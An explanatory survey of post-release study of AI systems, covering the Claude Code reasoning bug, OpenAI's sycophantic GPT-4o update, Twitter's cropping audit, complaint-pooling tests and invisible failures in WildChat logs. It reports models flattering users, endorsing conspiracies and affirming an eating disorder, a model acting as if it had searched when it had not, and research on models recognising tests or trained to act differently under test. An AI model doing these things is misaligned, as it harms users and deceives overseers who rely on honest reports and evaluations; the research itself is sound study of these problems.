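# Studying AI systems after release through their users, and what users need to know about where a system succeeds and fails

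## Testing before release, study after release, and what a user has to know

Developers test an AI system before they release it. After release, people use it for purposes the developers did not plan for, form beliefs about what it can do, and decide whether to follow each answer. Two bodies of research deal with this later stage. The first is post-deployment study, which is any measurement of a system's behaviour once people are using it. The second, from psychology and human-computer interaction, examines what users believe about a system and whether those beliefs help them accept its good answers and reject its bad ones.

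A fault in Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, shows why testing before release is not enough. The assistant writes out its reasoning as it works and keeps it in the conversation, so that it can later check why it made an edit. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break. The software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every later turn. Programmers who returned after such a break found that the assistant kept working but seemed forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices.

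According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change did not alter the underlying language model, and it had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests of the parts and of the whole program, and everyday use by staff. An unrelated change to the display suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Complaints from users, some with reproducible examples, led engineers to the cause, and the company fixed the bug on April 10.

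### Six ways to study a system

The cheapest way to examine a system is an offline test, which scores it on a fixed set of inputs with no user involved. In a laboratory user study, researchers recruit a few people and watch them work with the system. An A/B test gives two versions of a live product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. *HINT*, a 2022 paper by Chen, Schnabel and colleagues on testing AI features with people in the loop, rates these three methods by cost and by how much they reveal. It rates offline tests as cheap, large in scale and poor in detail, and laboratory studies as expensive, small in scale and rich in detail. A/B tests supply data at scale but expose real users to the system's failures.

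Three other methods matter once a product is in use. Log analysis means searching records of real use for patterns. User reports are complaints and examples that people send in. In a field study, researchers go to the clinic, office or home where people use the system.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost to run | Who bears the harm of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | How often the system is right on inputs chosen in advance | How people react to it; inputs nobody thought to include | Low | Nobody outside the developer |
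| Laboratory user study | Why people misread or misuse the system | Rare faults; habits that take months to form | High | A few recruited participants |
| A/B test | Whether a change alters what users do | Their reasons, and often their goals | Medium, and it needs a working product | Users who get the worse version |
| Log analysis | Patterns across very many real exchanges | What the user wanted and did afterwards | Low per exchange, for those with access | Users who have already met the fault |
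| User reports | Faults nobody was looking for | Faults that users overlook or never mention | Low to collect, high to sort | Users who have already met the fault |
| Field study | Effects of the workplace on the system and of the system on the work | How common the same effects are elsewhere | High | People at the site, unless someone checks each output |

A better offline score can be a poor guide to the result of an A/B test. The travel company Booking.com had offline scores and A/B test results for many of its products, and Bernardi and colleagues (2019), in *150 successful machine learning models*, warned that model performance and business performance are different things. Data Science Central's account of the paper gives the correlation between improvements in the two as −0.1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even so, a bad model could have sold fewer hotel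 rooms than a good one. The same account suggests that after years of improving a system, a company may have little left to gain, so higher offline scores make no difference that customers would notice.

User reports and usage logs work best together. After OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 model in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, prompting the company to check the model's verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent. No drop in test scores had signalled the change. A later analysis of usage data found that one optional personality setting, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as in all other traffic. That concentration led engineers to a training reward that had favoured metaphors with creatures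 in them.

Developers can also search logs without waiting for a complaint. OpenAI has AI models look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and then judge whether something ChatGPT did might explain it. Outsiders mostly can't repeat such work, because real conversations are private and, as OpenAI acknowledges, the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model.

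Field studies record information that logs don't contain. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used an AI to screen photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. But *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in a national screening programme, found that the system reached 94.7% accuracy for disease that threatened sight. Retina specialists re-read every image in that study, which is an expensive way to protect patients from errors.

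### Why behaviour changes after release

The most familiar cause is a difference in inputs. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell blind children who is nearby and where they are. The glasses combined a leading model for locating people with a face-recognition model that had scored above 90% in earlier tests. On realistic data, where people did not always face the camera, the two together recognised 10% of the people present. Microsoft draws a lesson about combining models, but most of the drop probably came from the turned heads, since two models that were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right about 81% of the time.

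A second cause is chance. A language model normally picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Running a test set once captures little of that variation. Even a large test can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a test of a million. Each user sees a tiny, unrepresentative sample of what the system can produce. Chen and colleagues point out that a good average doesn't help someone who runs into a few failures early and gives up.

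A system's behavior also depends on the product around the model. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from a government-backed safety institute, distinguishes the model from the system people use, which includes filters, search tools and stored instructions. A bare model that invents a fact may get a historical date wrong, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a system with permission to act may then pay the refund. Even small changes to the product can affect quality. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that capped the length of its messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but after the release engineers ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop.

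Users also adapt their behavior, so an error can matter more or less than its share of an offline score suggests. When PeopleLens missed a face because the camera was pointing at someone's chest, the child could correct the error by looking up in response to the feedback. But children were baffled when it named a person who had already left, and they had no way to correct that. An offline test that counts each error as one mistake gives the wrong priorities for fixing them.

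What people ask for also changes over time. In a 2026 OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during the life of a single model than between one model and its successor. Changes OpenAI made to the product during a model's life may explain part of that variation.

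The last cause, specific to recent AI, is that some models can tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the runs from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models a similar question. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family of closed models scored highest.

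It is less clear whether this spoils the tests. A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may do so without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. But it also describes a model that researchers trained to behave differently under test. Recognising tests can therefore distort the results in principle, but how much it does so in ordinary products remains uncertain.

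Williams and colleagues tried to address several of these causes at once by testing with real conversations. They took past ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. In 13 comparisons where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it 7 times. The method was weaker at forecasting actual rates. Overall, its forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. One fault, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as predicted. Replaying old conversations narrows the gap between testing and use, but the model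 still has to be checked after release.

### What a user can know about a system

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a thing works or behaves, which they use to predict it and decide how to act. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who believes that a computer remembers typed text once you press "save". That belief is enough to predict that switching off too early will lose the work. It is a functional mental model, which covers how to use something, whereas a structural mental model covers how and why it works. In this example, a structural model would include the fact that typed text is held in memory that empties when the power goes off, and that saving copies the text to a disk.

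Either kind of knowledge is enough to use the save button without problems. It may not be enough with an AI, because a person can operate the system well, and even understand its general design, without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Users have to learn separately when the system errs. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, give the examples of doctors who know for which diseases and groups of patients a diagnostic AI predicts well, and drivers who know when they must take over from the car. Researchers call the line between the inputs an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary.

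People learn some of this from experience if they see how their choices turn out. In a 2015 experiment, participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgment, even though the algorithm was better on average. Steyvers and Kumar note that those participants chose only once and never learned the result. In later experiments, people made many choices and came to rely on an AI selectively, in one case about as well as the best possible strategy.

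### Following the AI and overriding it

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on machines such as autopilots and plant controllers, separated two things that everyday speech runs together. Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, for want of time to switch it on. Lee and See described the failures of reliance as misuse and disuse, terms they took from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they left a faulty navigation system in charge and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers were guilty of disuse. Overreliance and underreliance are the corresponding terms for an AI that gives advice:

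| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The user overrides it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

These labels depend on the outcome, so they can be harsh on the user. Someone who follows an AI that is usually right, on a case with no warning signs, has made a sensible decision even if the answer proves wrong. Lee and See acknowledge that relying on imperfect automation can be reasonable even though it sometimes leads to bad outcomes.

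Users need to know where a system fails, because a general sense of how good it is does not help them much. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. It is highly specific when it also follows differences between the machine's functions, or between one moment and the next. As an invented example, suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and its user, working alone, is right on 70% of any batch. A user who always follows the AI gets 80 right. A user who knows only that the AI fails a fifth of the time, and so overrides it on 20 cases picked at random, can expect to get 64 right from the cases left to the AI and 14 from the overrides. That makes 78, fewer than if the user had always followed the AI. A user who knows where the AI's errors are and overrides exactly those 20 cases can expect to get 94 right.

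Research reviewed by Lee and See suggests that people don't necessarily abandon a machine when they learn of a fault in it. Operators kept relying on faulty automation if they knew of the fault beforehand, and a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one. That evidence comes largely from control tasks in which a fault could stay the same long enough for operators to learn it, whereas a chatbot's faults may change as its maker updates it. Still, the evidence supports Lee and See's advice that designers aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust, and show users how a system's past performance depends on the situation.

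To follow that advice, a designer needs a record of how the system performs in each situation. For situations that only real users create, that record has to come from study after release. Singapore AISI calls such monitoring essential, and the US standards agency NIST has devoted a report to it. But users can't work around a fault that only the developer knows about. The Claude Code bug lasted only until the program was restarted, so programmers who knew of it could have escaped it by restarting after a break, but for fifteen days nobody was in a position to tell them.

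Telling users may not be enough either. Earlier that March, Anthropic had lowered how much Claude Code reasoned by default before answering and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent. The company added a notice at start-up and a visible control for turning the setting back up, but most users kept the lower default.

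## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: a fault that release tests missed and users reported

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version praised people lavishly and agreed with them when it should not have, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Unlike the Claude Code bug, which left the underlying model unchanged, this fault came from the model's training. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed before the launch that something was off.

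OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out the week after the release and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, called this explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and covers the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

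### What changed in training

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year and made them all in much the same way. Engineers first train a base model on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

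The April update combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of the user and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

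A thumbs-up records how a person feels about one reply, usually just after reading it. Someone with a weak business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and give the reply a thumbs-up, which still counts in the reply's favour if they lose money on the plan months later.

Giving user approval more weight can change what a model learns. In an invented example, a frank reply to the business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply starts to score higher once approval passes a third of the total, even though users' tastes stay the same.

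### What the tests showed before launch

The offline tests, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, but also covered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process.

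In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained to raise. The other measures, such as how much people use the product and which of two replies they prefer, may also favour flattery.

The only warning came from experienced staff who chat with each new model before launch, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The decision was harder at the time than it looks now, since testers may dislike a new tone simply because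 they are used to the old one.

### What users noticed and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, but users noticed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Other people posted ChatGPT replies that endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged users to stop taking their medication. Some users tested the model deliberately. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

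OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

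OpenAI then changed its release process so that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and a bad personality, could block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the judgement of staff who try the model, and sometimes let volunteers use a new version before everyone else. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

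Events since then give only a partial picture of how well these changes work. In November 2025, six months after OpenAI announced the changes, users again caught a fault that the tests had missed, the "goblin" habit of GPT-5.1, though it was far less serious. A test for sycophancy doesn't detect other kinds of faults that nobody has thought to look for. OpenAI's newer method of replaying past conversations through an unreleased model is one attempt to find such faults before release.

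Users also disagree about what they want. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist and about feeling attached to it began rising soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, almost a year before the faulty update, so withdrawing that update could not have dealt with the whole problem.

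In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o in August 2025, 1,332 of the forum's 4,898 posts expressed anger at the new version, objected to the loss of GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. At least 406 of these complaints (30%) involved therapy, companionship or some other emotional tie, although companionship and social or emotional issues account for only about 2% of messages in OpenAI's usage data. Other users had complained in April that GPT-4o was too eager to please, so OpenAI could not have determined by counting complaints which group to satisfy.

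### How Twitter users tested a live system

Complaints can reveal that a fault exists without showing how common it is. In an earlier case, Twitter users, and later the company itself, tried to measure a fault in the algorithm that Twitter had used since 2018 to crop photos for display. The algorithm predicted which point in a picture would draw the human eye and placed the crop around that point.

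In September 2020 a student posted images on Twitter to illustrate a suspected racial bias in another product. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), Twitter's previews repeatedly showed only the white faces. Other users ran their own tests. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* mentions a picture of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell, which the algorithm cropped to show McConnell.

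Researchers call this a user-driven audit, in which ordinary users come together without an organiser to investigate a system they use. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that some of these audits have led large companies to change an algorithm or stop using it.

Twitter had tested its image-cropping algorithm before release. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that the company placed two faces from different groups in one image, recorded which face the algorithm chose, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. Twitter found no racial or gender bias. One user ran a similar test of 92 trials, and the algorithm favoured Black faces over white ones, the opposite of what the viral examples suggested.

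The company then ran a much larger test. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, paired photographs of celebrities 10,000 times for each comparison. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the algorithm favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points relative to an even split, so it chose the white person about 54% of the time. It favoured women over men by 8 points.

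The sizes of the tests largely explain why they disagreed. The margin of error is about 10 points either way with 92 trials, about 7 with 200, and 1 with 10,000. A test with 200 trials would miss a true split of 54 to 46 about four times in five.

The choice of photographs mattered too. The user's test had placed faces on a white background, whereas most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds. Yee and colleagues speculated that the algorithm favoured high contrast, which would give an advantage to light skin against a dark background and dark skin against a light one. When they scored each photograph separately instead of side by side, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. None of these tests sampled the photographs that people actually posted, so they don't show how often the algorithm unfairly cropped someone out on Twitter.

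Users had also complained that the algorithm cropped pictures of women to show their bodies. In a sample of 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, about three crops per hundred missed the head, and these centered on things like the number on a sports shirt. People who saw such a crop may have described it correctly but been wrong about its cause.

Twitter began testing uncropped photographs on phones in March 2021 and later gave them to everyone. It had concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, even if the algorithm treated every group equally. Users did not measure the bias well with their tests, but they raised a question the company's own test had appeared to settle. Later that year, Twitter held a contest that invited people to find further biases in the algorithm, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm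 Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022).

### A system for pooling complaints

After the update, likes and reposts pushed similar complaints to the top of people's feeds. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suspect that this rough pooling of complaints helped get the update withdrawn quickly. It works best for faults that are funny or shocking and that anyone can reproduce. Complaints about an undramatic fault that affects a small group of people may never spread.

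They propose a permanent reporting system for each AI product. The developer could run it, or a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. A developer can compare reports with its own records and fix the product, but it can also ignore what it finds. An outside body can apply pressure through the press or the courts, though it may know little beyond what the reports contain.

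The organiser then decides who may report. This can include people who never use the product, such as the relatives of a ChatGPT user or the patients of a doctor who uses an AI to take notes. A report on a chatbot might be the transcript and a few sentences about what went wrong. It could also record the date, the person's background, how serious the problem seemed and what a better answer would have been.

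Next the organiser pools the reports as they arrive. Software can group complaints with similar wording, or a statistical test can check for a particular kind of harm. The organiser also needs to know which patterns will lead to action. If many ChatGPT users reported dangerous flattery after an update, OpenAI could restore the old version and examine why its tests had missed the problem. If doctors reported that an AI system repeatedly made mistakes about medication, a hospital could warn its staff and contact the supplier.

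Existing complaint systems suggest that pooling reports makes a difference. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from them. In the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, by contrast, officials search for side effects that people report unusually often, and they have discovered several this way.

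### Turning reports into a statistical test

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test for whether a system harms one group more than others. The test compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. If young men make up 10% of users and 17.5% of reports, they appear in the reports 1.75 times as often as expected from their share of users.

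That ratio reflects both how often group members suffer harm and how readily they report it. To separate the two, the organiser has to assume a limit on how much more readily the group reports harm than the average user does. If its members file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average user, their risk of harm is at least 1.75 divided by 1.25, or 1.4 times the average.

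Reports arrive one at a time, and checking after each one raises the chance of a false alarm. One version of the test accounts for this by imagining a gambler for each group. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that are fair if the group is not over-represented beyond a set limit. If the group is within that limit, the gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups to at most 10%, the test raises an alarm only when a gambler reaches $290.

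The researchers ran several versions of the test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Every version flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, between February 22 and April 20, 2021. Studies published later confirmed the risk to young men. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and they had government figures on who had received the vaccine.

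This test would not have caught the ChatGPT fault if it affected every group equally, because each group's share of the reports would have stayed the same. A system for detecting that kind of fault has to look for a rise in reports over time. Dai, Garcia and colleagues built a system that raises an alarm when a topic becomes much more common in Reddit posts than before. When run on past posts, it detected the growth in emotional use of ChatGPT by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem.

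### Can people without technical training find faults?

A report is useful only if the person who files it can describe the failure. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, using a model that was more than 99% accurate at judging whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses. They showed its mistakes to online workers, who wrote 163 short explanations of what might have gone wrong, such as thin frames or a face turned to the side. Workers also wrote 55 reports about a program that captions images.

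Ten people with experience building AI then used a tool called Deblinder, which places related phrases near each other on a map, to explore the reports about glasses. They used it to form theories about where the model failed, which they could test on new photographs. All ten found consistent weaknesses, and the model improved when the researchers retrained it with extra examples of those weaknesses. One participant was so impressed by the reports that they doubted online workers had written them.

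But the workers had an easier job than real users because the researchers had already picked out the mistakes. Cabrera and colleagues also warn that such reports can be misleading. Several people may blame transparent frames even though the model handles most of them correctly, or the real cause may be that the glasses in those photographs were all worn low on the nose. Deblinder therefore lets a developer search for more photographs of the same kind, or darken the frames in a picture and see whether the model's answer changes.

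*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes Lam and colleagues' "end-user audits", in which people without technical training lead large investigations of an algorithm. Their software, IndieLabel, helps users look for possible biases and write a report for the people responsible for the algorithm. Users still need help to form a theory, collect evidence and present it.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, used doctors' comments to study software that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. Over 16 months, doctors at a large US hospital system used the software in 50,123 appointments and sent 467 written comments. Of the 390 that concerned safety, 72 described errors about medication, such as wrong doses or misspelt drug names. The comments showed that dangerous errors occurred, but not how often.

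### Who reports, who stays silent and who might cheat

Only 55 of the 470 doctors sent those comments, and one doctor sent 151 of them. The second-largest group of safety comments, 67 in all, was about sleep medicine, but it appears to reflect a single specialist who wrote often, so it does not show that the software was especially bad at sleep medicine. The other 415 doctors may also have seen errors, since a doctor can correct a note without telling anyone.

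Dai, Gradu and colleagues used real mortgage data and simulated complaints to study the effect of uneven reporting. They looked for groups in which lenders often refused applicants with healthy finances. In the hardest case, the applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to complain, even though their refusals were not the harm being studied. The quickest version of the test, at one setting, then raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it picked out faced only 5% more of the real harm than average. The betting version needed 1,688 reports and found groups that faced 71% more. Waiting for stronger evidence gave some protection against misleading complaints but delayed the alarm.

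A harder problem is that perhaps nobody knows how many people were unaffected. The vaccine researchers could look up how many young men had received a dose. An outside group that collects complaints about ChatGPT usually has no comparable figures, and it can't get them from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. Without them, a rise in complaints may mean that the product has got worse, that more people are using it, or that a news story has prompted people to complain.

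People can also coordinate their reports, as when they flood a film or restaurant with bad reviews. The basic form of the statistical test is vulnerable to this because it treats each report as independent. If a few dozen reports are enough to raise an alarm, that many false ones may trigger it.

Dai, Raji and colleagues accept that reports are flawed evidence, but reply that an organiser can check a sample of them, estimate how reporting differs between groups, and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. Several of their suggestions have not yet been tried in a real public system, and they argue that only building one will show how people behave. Their reply is a reasonable defence of using reports to find faults, but a less convincing one of using them to measure how common a fault is. For that, the organiser needs usage records or a separate test, as Twitter did.

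They also acknowledge that a good report may lead nowhere. A company can decline to act on a fault, and outside projects often close when their funding ends. Connecting complaints to responses is easier in a small product. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI note-taker whose makers received just over 107 comments from users in about three months. They linked every comment to an investigation and recorded the outcome. Some comments led to software changes, while others showed that a doctor had expected a feature to work differently. In one case, a patient's information had appeared in another patient's record, and the investigators could not immediately tell why.

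## What 100,000 ChatGPT conversations show about failures users do not report

OpenAI learned from user complaints that its April 2025 update had made ChatGPT sycophantic. Other faults may go unreported because users don't notice a wrong answer, or notice it and just close the window. Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof, of the company Bigspin AI, searched 100,000 logged ChatGPT conversations for what they call invisible failures, in which the user gives no overt sign that anything went wrong. In a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), they compared failures in conversations with skilled and unskilled users.

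### Where the conversations came from

Companies keep chatbot conversations private, so Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected their own for *WildChat* by offering free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They ran the service on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree to the terms and then confirm separately that the researchers could publish their data. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the service gathered about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and similar details before releasing the conversations.

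The contributors were not typical ChatGPT users. Zhao and colleagues think most had some connection with the IT industry, and links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums. Anonymity may also have attracted people with requests they would not make from a registered account. Automatic filters marked about 10% of user messages as toxic, and most of those were sexual. About three-quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5, the weaker of the two models.

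Variations on a single prompt also make up a large share of the data. For their follow-up, Potts and Sudhof drew 1,000 English conversations from a larger version of WildChat for each month between May 2023 and July 2025. They found 4,335 variations on a prompt that went viral in 2023, which asks the chatbot to write instructions for the image generator Midjourney. All of them date from before October 2024, so they account for about a quarter of the sample up to then. The prompt seems to have worked badly with the models of the time. The original 100,000 conversations come from the same period, so this prompt may have produced many of the failures in them.

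Later data also include traffic that was not ordinary conversation. Potts and Sudhof estimate that more than 200,000 conversations in the larger version came from what looks like a bot in chat groups for the game Blockman Go. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most such traffic.

### How AI models labelled the failures

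The researchers had AI models read the 100,000 conversations closely in two stages. In the first, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) separately tagged what happened in the turns of each conversation, using a set of more than 60 tags. Some tags describe the user's actions, such as correcting the AI or repeating a request. Others describe the AI's, such as contradicting itself or making an assumption without mentioning it. The models had devised the tags over several rounds, with guidance from the researchers.

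In the second stage, a model read a report of those tags and judged whether the conversation had failed. It labeled a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the AI, expressing frustration or restating the request, and invisible otherwise. It labeled conversations with both kinds "mixed".

The models marked 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations as failures. Of these, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. By this measure, almost half of all the conversations went wrong without any sign from the user.

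The second stage also sorted the invisible failures into eight types, three of which were far more common than the rest. The most common was the walkaway, in which the conversation ends with the user's problem unsolved and the user doesn't say so. For example, a user asks for seven cheap vegetarian dinners with prices, the AI lists four without prices, and the user doesn't reply.

In a silent mismatch, the AI gives a plausible answer to a different question. For example, a student might paste in an essay introduction and ask for help shortening it, but the AI might write a new introduction on the same subject. The student then moves on to the next paragraph without mentioning the change.

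The third type is the confidence trap, in which the AI states something false with no hint of doubt and the user accepts it. For example, a traveller might ask whether a passport with four months left is valid for a country that requires six. The AI says it is, and the traveller goes on to ask about hotels.

A conversation can belong to more than one type. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT confidently named Baltimore. It then gave totals of 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago. When the user asked which city had the most homicides, it named Chicago without mentioning its earlier answer. The labelling model classed this as both a confidence trap and a "contradiction unravel", in which the AI reverses itself without admitting it. Other types include conversations that drift off the subject and ones in which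 the AI keeps repeating an answer the user has rejected.

### Why programmers' failures are easier to see

Visible failures were most over-represented in software development. Faulty code often fails as soon as the programmer runs it, and the programmer can paste the error message back into the chat. A user who asks about medieval history gets no error message if the answer is wrong, so confidence traps were more common than expected in conversations about factual knowledge. Silent mismatches were likewise more common than expected in creative writing, where a competent poem may still not be the one the user had in mind.

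Programmers may also be more inclined to argue with an AI. In their follow-up, Potts and Sudhof excluded the Midjourney and Blockman Go conversations and had a model rate how skilfully the user handled the AI in each of the rest. Failures occurred in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled, partly because the most skilled users attempted harder tasks. But 59% of the failures in the most skilled users' conversations were visible, compared with 12% for the least skilled.

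This comparison is partly circular. The model rated users as skilled when they questioned answers and asked for improvements, and as less skilled when they passively accepted answers. A failure counts as visible when the user objects to it. People who object often will therefore tend to score highly on both skill and visible failures, whatever else they know about AI. The result fits the pattern in software, but it can't show that teaching people about AI would make them notice more errors.

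A developer who counts complaints may conclude that an AI is worse at programming than at law or medicine, even if its legal and medical answers contain just as many errors but readers can't recognise them.

### Do newer models fail less?

The models in WildChat are now old, so the researchers took 2,000 of its exchanges in which the user sent one message and got one answer, and gave the same messages to models from 2025 and early 2026. They labelled the new answers in the same way. The newer models failed less than 10% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the original answers. Most of the remaining failures were invisible.

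The failure rate fell sharply, and some of the tags suggest why. Off-topic drift appeared in 74 of the original answers and in none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The share of answers written without asking a needed question fell from 39.5% to 21.7%. But Sonnet gave people more than they had asked for in 27.9% of its answers, up from 17.2%. Each of the three models that tagged the new answers was also judging some that it had written itself.

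We can conclude much less from the finding that most failures stayed invisible. A failure becomes visible when the user reacts to it, and no users replied to the new answers in this test, so almost no failures could become visible, however obvious the error. The test also used requests from 2023 and 2024, and people may ask more of AI now. The requests went directly to the models, without the search tools and other features of a product like ChatGPT.

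### How reliable are the labels?

The same difficulty affects the 79% figure. According to Zhao and colleagues, only about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. In the other 59%, the user writes nothing after seeing the answer, so a satisfied user looks the same as one who gave up. Among longer conversations, only 50% of failures were invisible.

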